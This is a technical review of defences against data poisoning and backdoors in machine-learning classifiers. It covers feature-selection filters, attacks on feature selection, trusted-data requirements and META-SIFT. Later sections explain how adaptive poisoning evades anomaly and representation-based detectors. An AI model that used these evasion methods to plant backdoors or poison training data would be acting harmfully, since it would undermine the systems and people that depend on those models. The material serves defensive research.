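Attackers usually put a trigger in features that strongly influence the model's decisions, so that it works with little poison. The filter relies on this, because a defender can try to find the same features. It needs no trusted data, which is expensive in this field because experts have to check it. It also doesn't use a network's representations, so it works for models based on decision trees, which don't have any.

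1. Train a decision tree to tell malicious examples from benign ones, and rank the features by their importance in the tree. Keep only the top few.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters using these features.
3. Treat the largest cluster as clean. Train a model on this cluster and all the malicious examples.
4. Calculate the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, 5% of the clusters at a time, and retrain the model after each addition.
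5. Stop when the clean set contains 80% of the clusters.
6. Discard the other clusters, or patch them by overwriting their most important features with values from the clean set.
7. Train the final model.

The tree ranks features by how much they reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of a group is malicious, its entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

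A group of 50 malicious and 50 benign examples has an entropy of 1. Suppose that splitting it by the number of external addresses contacted gives one group with 45 malicious and 5 benign examples and another with 5 malicious and 45 benign. Each has an entropy of about 0.47, so the split reduces the entropy by about 0.53. Splitting them on a noise feature instead would leave both groups about half malicious and barely reduce the entropy.

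For network traffic, the filter keeps 4 of about 1,100 features. Keeping more features covers more possible triggers but makes the clusters harder to find.

The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, grows clusters outwards from dense regions. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, whereas activation clustering always splits a class in two. Poisoned examples with the same trigger should have similar values on the selected features and so fall into a few clusters. This similarity can hide them from a detector based on neighbour distances, but here it makes them easier to remove together.

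A high loss is suspicious in step 4, whereas in anti-backdoor learning a low early loss is suspicious because the network has trained on the poison. The model in step 4 has trained only on data that the defender believes to be clean, so it should do well on clusters that resemble this data and badly on benign examples with unusual values in important features. The clusters that contain poison should then be among the last to join the clean set. Adding 5% at a time requires about 16 rounds of training, which is practical for decision trees and small networks but would take a lot of compute for a large model.

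### How well it worked and what it cost

The next table shows results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, on traffic from the Neris botnet. Attack success is the share of malicious test examples that the model classified as benign. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malicious traffic that the final model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. The false alarm rate is the share of benign traffic that the final model flags, not the filter's false positive rate.

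| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no filter | After discarding | F1 / false alarms | After patching | F1 / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 85.9% / 0.21% | 0.0% | 90.6% / 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% / 0.04% | 11.0% | 93.2% / 0.05% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% / 0.04% | 9.8% | 93.4% / 0.03% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 87.1% / 0.18% | 9.3% | 92.6% / 0.05% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 96.5% / 0.02% | 11.0% | 95.3% / 0.00% |

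Discarding the suspicious clusters almost stopped the attack at every poisoning rate. It did worst at 0.5%, where about 2.7% of the poisoned examples (about 19 of 714) reached the clean set and the attack still worked 6.5% of the time.

Discarding whole clusters can remove rare but legitimate kinds of traffic, and at two of the five poisoning rates the F1 fell to 86–87%. A false alarm rate of 0.21% would produce 2,100 false alarms for every million benign examples, compared with 200 at a rate of 0.02%. Severi and colleagues proposed patching to reduce the losses from discarding. Patching raised the average F1 from about 92% to 93%, but discarding gave a better F1 at three of the five poisoning rates and usually stopped more attacks. One possible reason is that patching keeps the poisoned examples in the training set and overwrites only some of their features, so part of the trigger may survive.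 For this botnet, patching is mainly useful for limiting the worst losses of accuracy.

The neural network did much worse. After the clusters were discarded, its F1 was only 46% to 65%, its false alarm rate was 0.8% to 1.6%, and 11% to 32% of the poison had ended up in the clean set. The quality of the result clearly depends on the type of model, even though the selection and clustering do not.

The filter also missed more poisoned examples when a stealthier trigger preserved the usual relationships between traffic features. With gradient boosting, between 31% and 65% of the poisoned examples ended up in the clean set. Selecting the right features therefore isn't enough if the poison has plausible values for them. The attack didn't necessarily succeed, though, because making the trigger look normal also makes it somewhat less effective.

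### What the filter assumes

The filter relies on the largest cluster being clean. If it contains poison, the first model learns that the trigger is normal. Other clusters with the same trigger then get a low loss, and the filter may add them to the clean set early. Severi and colleagues think an attacker would find this hard to do, because they would need to know where the benign data is densest and keep the trigger effective there. They know of no attack that targets such regions, and they don't know whether one could succeed.

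The filter also assumes that the trigger uses important features. In the first example, keeping the right 4 features raised the poison's shift from 0.8 to 12.7 standard deviations. But if the trigger lies entirely outside the 4 features kept, the shift is zero, and the filter would have worked better with all 1,100. Feature selection therefore makes a filter much better at detecting the expected kind of poison but unable to detect other kinds.

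This assumption suits security data better than images. A grey pixel in the corner of a photo doesn't help a classifier tell a bird from a plane until poisoning makes it informative. A ranking based on clean photos would therefore put that pixel near the bottom, and a filter that kept only the top features would discard the trigger before looking for it. Severi and colleagues say their approach relies on constraints that are specific to security data and unlikely to hold elsewhere.

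They acknowledge that even in security, an attacker might evade the filter by choosing less important features. They expect this to be difficult, because the attacker would need enough controllable features that don't overlap with the important ones. They also expect such a trigger to work less often, since the model relies less on those features. Both arguments are plausible, but they report no experiment testing either one. Also, the feature ranking comes from a decision tree trained on the suspect data, so poison might influence which features the filter keeps.

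## Can the choice of features be poisoned, and what makes it trustworthy?

Good features make poison much easier to find, but a defender who chooses them from suspect data lets the attacker influence the choice. The filter might then measure the wrong features and miss poison that looks abnormal on others. Severi and colleagues didn't test whether poison could change their feature ranking, but an older experiment with other selection methods suggests that a small amount can.

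### Poisoning the choice of PDF keywords

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. Keywords in a PDF mark the type of each item embedded in it, such as a script, and each feature was the number of times one keyword occurred. They used 114 keywords, 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and averaged their results over five random samples. They capped every count at 20, because an attacker who could repeat a keyword without limit would have unlimited influence on training.

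They tested three methods that fit a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*, which gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. All three choose the weights that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ ½(*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² + λΩ(*w*).

The label *y*ᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω(*w*) on large weights. The methods differ only in this penalty:

- LASSO uses the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. It selects the features whose weights are not zero.
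- Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.
- The elastic net uses an equal mixture of the two.

The poison was extra files with keyword counts optimised to raise the classifier's error. With less than 5% poison, or at most 15 added files, LASSO's choice of features was close to random. With 20% poison, or 75 files, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The error of the other two methods rose slightly less. Random copies of training files with flipped labels did much less damage.

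Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much. The attack worked about as well when Xiao and colleagues optimised the poison on a different set of 300 files from the same source.

### Measuring how much a selection has changed

Xiao and colleagues measured the damage with an index that Kuncheva proposed in 2007. If two selections each contain *k* of the *d* features and have *r* in common, the index is

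*I* = (*r* × *d* − *k*²) / (*k* × (*d* − *k*)).

Two random selections share *k*²/*d* features on average, and the index corrects for this. It is 1 when the selections are identical, about 0 when they overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less.

Suppose two selections each contain 30 of the 114 keywords. If they have 20 in common, the index is (20 × 114 − 900) / (30 × 84) = 1,380 / 2,520, or about 0.55. If they have 8 in common, it is 12 / 2,520, or about 0, because two random selections of 30 would share 7.9 keywords on average. Two random selections of 50 would share about 22.

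For each method, Xiao and colleagues compared the highest-weighted features after clean training with those after poisoned training. The index quickly fell to about zero as the share of poisoned data grew, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. They conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but an index near zero shows only that the original selection is gone. They describe, but didn't test, attacks that make a method select particular features. Such an attack might try to make a classifier rely on keywords that are easy to change in later malware.

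Even a random selection of features would badly weaken a filter. In the previous section's example, 4 of 1,100 features revealed the poison, and a random choice of 4 would include at least one of them only about 1.5% of the time.

### Why keeping few features is fragile

Suppose two keywords almost always occur together, so either predicts malware about equally well. Ridge regression splits the weight between them. LASSO tends to keep whichever fits slightly better and drop the other, so a few poisoned files can change which one it keeps. Xiao and colleagues think ridge regression was less affected by poisoning because it spreads the weight over more features, which reduces the influence of each training example.

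This seems to contradict LASSO's reputation for robustness. They explain that keeping few features helps against random errors, which vary from one sample to the next. Poisoned examples introduce a systematic error, because the attacker designs them all to push the model in the same direction.

Ridge regression's error also rose a lot, and a filter that measures every feature may miss the poison among irrelevant variation, so switching to ridge regression doesn't solve the problem. A defender could compromise by keeping somewhat more features than seem necessary. In the previous section's example, a detector with 16 features did almost as well as one with just the right 4. Keeping extra features might make the selection less fragile, although Xiao and colleagues tested classifiers, not filters.

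### Protecting the selection

The simplest protection is to select features using only trusted data, so that poison can't affect the choice. But trusted sets are usually small, and Xiao and colleagues note that feature selection is typically unstable even without an attack, so a selection based on a few hundred examples may be poor. Selecting on clean data also misses features that become informative only through poisoning, such as the grey pixel in the photos of planes.

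A defender can also fix the features in advance using knowledge of the field. Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a text filter that accepts only documents whose words are all on an approved list. The attacker can learn the list but can't change it by adding documents. However, the filter depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the list, and if they overlooked an important feature, collecting more data won't correct the mistake.

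If the defender has to select features on suspect data, removing outliers first sounds sensible but is circular. With many features, outliers may stand out only after the defender has found the few features that matter, and the outliers can spoil the search for those features. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, proved that a single corrupted example with large enough values can make LASSO and many similar methods select the wrong features. They proposed a simpler method that limits the influence of extreme values:

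1. For each feature, multiply its value by the label in every example.
2. Discard the products with the largest absolute values. The number to discard is the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
3. Add up the remaining products.
4. Select the *k* features whose totals have the largest absolute values.

Suppose there are nine clean examples and one poisoned example. Feature A is useful, so its product is 1 in every clean example, and its product is 0 in the poisoned one. Feature B is useless, with a product of 1 in five clean examples and −1 in the other four, but 50 in the poisoned one. Without step 2, A's total is 9 and B's is 51, so B looks more useful. Step 2 discards the largest product for each feature, which leaves totals of 8 and 1, so A looks more useful. Some poison may survive this step, but no surviving product can be larger than the ones discarded for the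 same feature, which limits the damage.

With *n* clean examples and *p* features, of which *k* matter, the method can tolerate a number of corrupted examples proportional to

*n* / (√*k* × log *p*).

The result leaves out a constant, so it shows only how the tolerance scales. For instance, the tolerable number halves if four times as many features matter. In simulations with 1,600 clean examples and 4,000 features, of which 10 mattered, the method found more of the right features than LASSO did. Once more than about 4% of the data was corrupted, LASSO gave almost every feature a weight near zero.

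Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that clean features are independent and rarely take extreme values. Keywords in PDF files and words in emails often occur together, so the proof doesn't cover them. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

A similar idea works for principal components, the main directions of variation that the subspace score relies on. Distant poison can increase the variance and pull these directions towards itself, but it barely changes the median distance from the median, so a robust method can use a measure like that instead of the variance. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated poisoning against a network-traffic detector based on principal components and developed a defence with robust statistics. *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) later studied regression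 that relies on dimensionality reduction.

For images, the defender can take the features from a frozen encoder, a network that was trained earlier on other data and whose parameters no longer change. Peri and colleagues' neighbour filter benefited in this way from networks trained on clean data. New poison can't change how such an encoder computes features. But the defender then has to trust the encoder's training data, which may come from the open web. The image encoder CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet.

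### What the true centroids are worth

Detectors usually also estimate what normal data look like, and trustworthy features don't protect that estimate from poisoning. As described earlier, Steinhardt and colleagues compared a filter that uses the true class centroids with one that calculates them from poisoned data.

If the centroids are fixed, it is possible to limit the damage from every attack at once. Let *L*(θ) be the average loss on clean data of a model with parameters θ. Let *m*(θ) be the largest loss that any example accepted by the filter could have under that model, and let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any choice of θ,

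clean loss after training ≤ *L*(θ) + ε × *m*(θ).

The right-hand side is the highest total loss the model θ could have on the clean and poisoned data together. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can't be higher than this. Its loss on the clean data alone can't be higher either, because losses are never negative.

For example, suppose a model θ has an average clean loss of 0.02, and no accepted example could have a loss above 0.2 under it. If ε is 0.3, the trained model's clean loss is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. For the SVMs they used, the average loss is at least as high as the error rate, so the same limit applies to the error rate.

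The next table shows test errors at ε = 0.3. Besides the handwritten ones and sevens, Steinhardt and colleagues used photos of dogs and fish, with features from Inception-v3, a frozen encoder.

| Task | No poison | Limit, true centroids | Strongest attack, true centroids | Strongest attack, estimated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 1% | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 10% | 4% | 22% |

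The error on dogs and fish reached 22% even though the attacker couldn't change the encoder. The attack moved the centroids, which rotated the line between them and changed the region the filter accepted. If the two classes are the same size and all the poison sits at one point with the same label, an ε of 0.3 moves that class's centroid 37.5% of the way towards the poison. An ε of 0.05 moves it only about 9% of the way, which helps explain why both tasks were still safe at that level.

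Filtering with the true centroids did not always prevent damage. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean data still raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant, and the two class centroids were close together. The filter therefore accepted a large region in which the attacker could place harmful examples.

The limits are approximate. They assume the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. Calculating them also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to compare filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a finished model.

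### Fitting the detector on curated data

A defender can't know the true centroids but may be able to check a small part of the data by hand. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, fit a separate detector for each class on such a trusted set. One detector scores an example by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example with the same label. They set the threshold at, for instance, the 99th percentile of the trusted examples' own scores.

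This also lets the defender choose a threshold without knowing the poisoning rate. The filter should remove about 1% of clean examples, however much poison there is. The attacker may know all the filter's parameters, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* assumes, but can't change them by adding data.

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter on an improved version of the attack that Xiao and colleagues used. With 20% poison, the error of a spam classifier rose from 11.2% to 19.5% without a filter, but only to 11.4% with the neighbour detector. For handwritten ones and sevens, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter and to 7.0% with one. Randomly flipped labels were harder to find because the examples were otherwise normal. On the spam data, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%, so much of the damage remained.

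However, the trusted set in each test was as large as the training set, at 200 emails in one test and 800 digits in the other. A defender with 800 trusted digits could train on those alone. The error would presumably be close to the 3.7% that Paudice and colleagues measured after clean training, which is lower than the 7.0% they got with the filter. Filtering makes sense only when the trusted set is too small to train a good model, and these experiments don't show how well the filter works in that case.

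### Measuring each example's effect on accuracy

A defender who doesn't know which features matter could directly check whether each training example lowers the model's accuracy. Reject on Negative Impact, a method by Nelson and colleagues, does this, and it worked against some attacks on spam classifiers.

Paudice and colleagues point out that retraining the model for each example takes a lot of computation. They also warn that the method can overfit when there are few examples compared with the number of features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and one normal training run took about 40 minutes in the tests of anti-backdoor learning, so retraining for every image would take almost four years on the same hardware.

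The defender still needs enough trusted examples to detect small changes in accuracy. With 500 test examples, the smallest measurable change is 0.2 percentage points, while a single poisoned example may have a much smaller effect. Many such examples could each pass the test and together do serious harm. The method also seems unsuitable for backdoors, because they may not lower accuracy on clean data.

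### How clean trusted data has to be

Many defences, including confusion training and ASSET, need trusted data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens if a few poisoned examples get into it. The table shows one test for each of five defences. Some work on a finished model instead of filtering the data, but all depend on a trusted set.

| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison added to it | Result with poison |
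|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which finds poisoned images | True positive rate | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which detects models with backdoors | AUROC | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | Attack success | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | Attack success | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, which limits harm from wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

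The frequency detector became practically useless after a single poisoned image got into its trusted set. MW-Net, by contrast, was still more accurate with 20 mislabelled images in 100 than a model with no defence, which reached 70%. So a defender can't assume that the same level of contamination is safe for every method. Paudice and colleagues also warn that their detector depends on the trusted data being clean, but they don't measure how quickly it fails as contamination increases.

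Picking examples at random from the suspect set is risky for the same reason. If a share π of the set is poisoned, the chance that *m* random examples are all clean is about (1 − π)ᵐ. For 100 examples, this is 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 37% at 1% and 0.6% at 5%.

Human inspection helps against some kinds of poison but not others. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 workers from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisoned images. On average, the workers found about 92% of the images with wrong labels and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. They missed more than 86% of the images with small changes and correct labels, and rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, a set that was 10% poisoned with images of this last kind would still be about 9.5% poisoned after inspection. People may do better with larger images.

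### Looking for clean data in a suspect set

A defender could also use a detector to choose which examples to trust, by taking those with the lowest suspicion scores. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods this way, taking the 100 least suspicious images from each class. In one test, where BadNets images made up a third of a class, the 100 images closest to the class centroid in raw pixels included 37 poisoned ones, compared with about 33 expected from a random choice. In another test, where 10% of the class was poisoned, a method that measured distance to a reconstructed class centre chose only poisoned images.

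META-SIFT searches for examples that a model trained on other clean examples would predict well. Suppose that some planes with a grey pixel are labelled "bird". A model trained only on clean images would classify them as planes, so its loss on the "bird" labels would be high. META-SIFT therefore tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other.

Trying every possible split would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each example a weight *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1 instead. It looks for weights that maximise

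Σ (1 − *v*ᵢ) × ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where θ are the parameters that minimise the weighted training loss Σ *v*ᵢ × ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect set for one epoch, with equal weights.
2. Go through the data once more and train a small second network to set each example's weight from its loss. Update the model with these weights along the way.
3. Repeat this with different random seeds. Zeng and colleagues used five pairs of networks.
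4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image before each pair weighs it, then average the weights.
5. Keep the examples with the highest weights in each class.

META-SIFT chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of them poisoned, in tests of 12 attacks that poisoned 10% to 33% of the target class or 20% of the whole dataset. It took about 500 seconds. The sifted images also worked as trusted data. On road signs, the I-BAU defense reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack to 10.7% with sifted images and 12.6% with images known to be clean, but only to 96.6% with randomly chosen suspect images.

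META-SIFT assumes that fewer than half of the examples in each class are poisoned. Tamang's CIFAR-10 test, in which half of one class was poisoned, would break this assumption. META-SIFT also becomes less reliable as the subset it selects grows. Against one clean-label attack on road signs, its precision stayed high only for subsets of up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a subset of this size is too small to train a good model, but it is large enough for most defences that need trusted data.

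### How much trusted data is enough

Zeng and colleagues found that existing defences mostly need fewer than 1,000 trusted examples, often less than 1% of the dataset. The number needed depends on the method and on how many features it measures. Suppose two class centroids are 6 units apart, and each feature has a variance of 1 within a class. The slab score uses the direction of the line between the centroids, which the defender estimates from trusted examples. The table shows the typical error in this estimate.

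| Features | Trusted examples per class | Error in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 100 | 38° |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 14° |
| 4 | 100 | 2° |

Good feature selection can greatly reduce the amount of trusted data a defender needs. With 4 well-chosen features, 100 trusted examples per class are plenty, but with 1,100 features, even 1,000 per class leave a noticeable error.

More trusted data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong source. Suppose 80% of legitimate mail is business letters and 20% is newsletters, but all the trusted examples are business letters. A threshold at the 99th percentile of their anomaly scores is meant to remove 1% of legitimate mail. If all the newsletters score above it, the filter will remove about 21%, and adding another thousand business letters to the trusted set won't change that. Trusted data can also become unrepresentative as the kinds of mail people send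 change.

Sifted data may have a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues suspect that META-SIFT favours especially consistent images, because an image must keep a high weight after random cropping and blurring to be selected. This may be why the data it selects sometimes worked slightly better than randomly chosen clean data for removing backdoors. But a detector fitted on these typical images might treat unusual clean ones as poison.

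## Why do filters miss poison made to pass them?

Trusted data and well-chosen features make a detector more accurate, but an attacker can still study the detector and design poison to pass it, which is called an adaptive attack. Anomaly detection assumes that harmful poison must look different from clean data. Adaptive attacks exploit the fact that the poison has to differ only as a whole to have any effect, so each poisoned example can still look normal to the detector that scores it.

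### Five filters against the same attack

Koh and colleagues defined five detectors (centroid distance, slab, loss, subspace and neighbour distance) and designed attacks to pass all of them. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the filter removed the 5% of each class with the highest scores. In total, the filter removed more examples than the attacker had added, so a detector that ranked the poison first would have caught most or all of it.

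The defender trained an SVM on the data left after filtering. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error under all of them. Their strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The poison added to the Enron data was only about 124 emails, or 3%. They also attacked a classifier for all ten handwritten digits, and its error rose from 7.5% to 15.2% with the centroid filter and to 13.7% with the loss filter.

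None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past every filter. Many were not designed to evade filters and were caught. The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues was designed to pass filters based on centroid distance and slab score, but its poison had a high loss, which a loss filter can detect. Even after Koh and colleagues strengthened the attack, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10%. A filter can therefore look effective only because nobody has yet designed an attack to evade it.

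### Poisoned examples that make one another look normal

The neighbour, subspace and loss scores all depend heavily on small groups of examples. They work well against accidental errors, such as faulty sensor readings, because these errors rarely resemble each other. But an attacker controls all the poisoned examples and can coordinate them.

Suppose a strange email is 10 units away from every clean email. If it is the only one of its kind, its fifth-nearest neighbour is at least 10 units away, and the filter will probably remove it. If it belongs to a large group of near-copies within 0.1 units of one another, its fifth-nearest neighbour is at most 0.1 units away. The filter then gives it a lower suspicion score than most clean emails, even though it is still 10 units away from them.

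The subspace score fails because a group of near-copies can pull one of the main directions towards itself. The loss score fails because the trial model learns to fit the group. A single odd email among thousands has little effect on the model, but with 124 near-copies, whatever lowers the loss on one lowers it on all of them, so fitting them reduces the total loss much more. Their loss is then low, and the filter keeps them.

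Koh and colleagues proved that grouping the poison this tightly does not make it less harmful to two-class SVMs and logistic regression, as long as the region the filter accepts for each class is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. Tightly grouped poison can produce any model that the same amount of scattered poison can. The proof treats the accepted region as fixed. Real poison shifts the region, but the shift usually helps the attacker. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because near-duplicates have almost the same effect.

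### The room inside the threshold

The centroid distance and the slab score work better against groups of poisoned points, because a small share of poison can't move a class average far. But an attacker can also predict a stable threshold, and may have a lot of room to place poison within it.

Take a class whose examples have 5,116 independent features, which is the number of features in the Enron data, and suppose each has a variance of 1. A clean example is typically √5,116, or about 72 units, from the centroid, so the threshold has to be at least that high. But the clean examples lie in many different directions, and their standard deviation along any one direction is only 1. Poison that lies 72 units away in a single direction gets the same score as an ordinary clean example. If it equals 3% of the class, it moves the class average by

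(0.03 / 1.03) × 72 ≈ 2.1 units,

or about twice the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. With 4 features instead of 5,116, a typical clean example is 2 units from the centroid, and the same calculation gives a shift of 0.06. The slab score would limit the poison's position along the line between the two centroids, but it ignores every other direction.

Real word counts aren't independent, so this example only shows why more features tend to give an attacker more room. Koh and colleagues suspect that the spam and film review tasks are easier to attack because they have many features and their classes are harder to separate. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because the task of telling photos of dogs from photos of fish has 2,048 features and only 1,800 training examples, yet simple filters can protect it fairly well. Koh and colleagues leave the question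 open.

A more sophisticated detector might still miss this kind of poison. Suppose somebody adds 100 men, each 1.85 metres tall, to a survey of heights. No single height is suspicious, but the average rises. Koh and colleagues similarly argue that when data follow a bell curve, even a perfect model of clean examples can't stop an attacker from skewing the data's statistics with individually plausible examples.

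### How much the attacker had to know

In these tests, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all of this. Koh and colleagues assumed it deliberately, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Knowing the test set can also be realistic, since somebody who wants a classifier to misjudge a particular website chooses the test examples, which the defender doesn't know.

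They also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the training procedure wrongly. In one test, the defender changed the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. When the defender used the centroid filter and a much weaker penalty, the error caused by one attack on Enron fell below 10%, but another attack still caused 22%. A stronger penalty limits the effect of each example, but it generally made the error worse. The model could less easily fit both the clean data and the poison, so it fitted the clean data less well.

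In two other tests, the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass over the data. All the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now greatly reduced the damage. This makes sense because the loss filter's scores depend on the model the defender trains, while the other filters' scores depend only on the data.

### When representations don't separate

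Detectors that use a neural network's representations rely on another assumption, latent separability, which means that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in those representations after training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed this for six existing attacks and built two new ones that violate it. The new attacks only require changing the training data, not controlling the training process.

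Qi and colleagues give two reasons why the representations of poisoned images usually separate from those of clean images. The network learns an unusually strong response to the trigger, as Tran and colleagues argue, or it can learn the trigger as a separate rule unrelated to what planes and birds look like. Neither reason holds if the trigger alone doesn't determine the label, because the network must then combine it with the rest of the image. The poisoned images' representations end up mixed in with the clean ones.

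The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each detector found. The main tests used 150 mislabelled images, about 0.3% of the training set. SCAn is another detector that looks for two groups within a class.

| Detector | Six existing attacks | Adaptive attack, blended pattern | Adaptive attack, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
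| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE provides the clearest evidence that adaptive attacks can evade filters, because the other three detectors also missed much of the poison from some of the existing attacks. After SPECTRE filtered the data, none of the six existing attacks worked more than 7.7% of the time, but the two adaptive attacks worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

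Poisoned and clean images differed less than before, but they still differed. Qi and colleagues trained an SVM on images labeled as poisoned or clean to find the best dividing line, and the two groups had different distributions. A detector given the right direction might therefore find some of this poison. But the defender doesn't have those labels, and the methods in the table look for a direction or grouping that stands out without them.

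Some detectors may have separated poisoned images from clean ones in earlier experiments partly because researchers chose the images to poison at random, which attackers could stop doing. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) examined two common attacks that choose images this way. Most of the chosen images were typical of their true class, and the more typical an image was, the further it ended up from the attacker's target class. A clear picture of a plane placed among birds, for example, is easier to spot than an ambiguous one.

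A trigger can also be hard to separate from clean data because it barely changes the image. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) puts the trigger into some of these waves, which spreads it thinly over the whole image. The network was already sensitive to the chosen waves, so it probably didn't need to develop a new, conspicuous response.

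At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, spectral signatures caught 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the clean ones on one network, DenseNet121, which is slightly worse than removing examples at random. The detector did better on two other networks but still caught only 45% and 33% of the poison, while flagging 6.3% and 7.2% of the clean examples. Activation clustering gave no useful signal either. On one network, the poisoned class had a silhouette score of 0.322, within the range of the nine clean classes (0.318 to 0.363).

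This attack requires more knowledge and access than the one by Qi and colleagues. Hammoud and Ghanem consider a defender who pays someone else to train the model, so the attacker knows the network's design and has the whole training set. Their work shows that representations can fail to reveal a backdoor, but the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who can only contribute data.

Detectors that monitor training can lose their signal in much the same way, as anti-backdoor learning did when the trigger was not a reliable shortcut. Filters that select a few features can instead miss a trigger that lies outside those features.

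### What evasion costs the attacker

Evading filters moderately weakened the attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, but did not ruin them. Without a filter, an ordinary attack with a blended pattern worked 89.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the adaptive version. They also varied how stealthy the attack was. SPECTRE found 67% of the poison in the least stealthy version, then 7% and finally none as stealth increased. But the attack's unfiltered success rate kept falling too, to 57% in the most extreme case. The patch attack lost less effectiveness and still worked 97.5% of the time.

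The attacker also can't make up for a weaker trigger by adding a lot more poison. With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, both attacks became much easier to detect because the network learned a strong response to the trigger. But using few poisoned images isn't enough to hide an ordinary attack. SPECTRE found 84% of the poison when the ordinary blended attack used only 50 images.

The most recent evidence comes from *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers that use thousands of features to detect malware among Windows programs. The attacker adds a trigger, a set of particular feature values, to harmless programs so that malware with the same values will later pass as harmless. Utomo and colleagues kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only their values.

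The main detector was Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and flags as suspicious any example that ends up alone after only a few splits. The table shows results at a poisoning rate of 1% on two datasets, EMBER 2018 and part of EMBER 2024. "Found" is the detector's true positive rate.

| Values in the trigger | 2018: attack success | 2018: found | 2024: attack success | 2024: found |
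|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values that occur together, 2021 method | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Values that occur together, new method | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values from typical harmless programs | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

Rare values make a strong trigger, but they make the poisoned programs easy to isolate. Values that often occur together in harmless programs hide the poison better. With the new method, switching to such values lowered the attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points on the older dataset and by almost nothing on the newer one. The first figure is uncertain because the three runs had a standard deviation of 19 points.

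Utomo and colleagues found the same general pattern with spectral signatures and a clustering detector, although clustering still caught between 27% and 44% of the stealthier poison. The attack's success also depended heavily on which programs the attacker poisoned. The table shows results for programs that resembled malware. When Utomo and colleagues chose programs to poison at random, even attacks using rare values succeeded only 15.7% of the time on the newer dataset, and those using the two kinds of co-occurring values succeeded 7% and 11% of the time.

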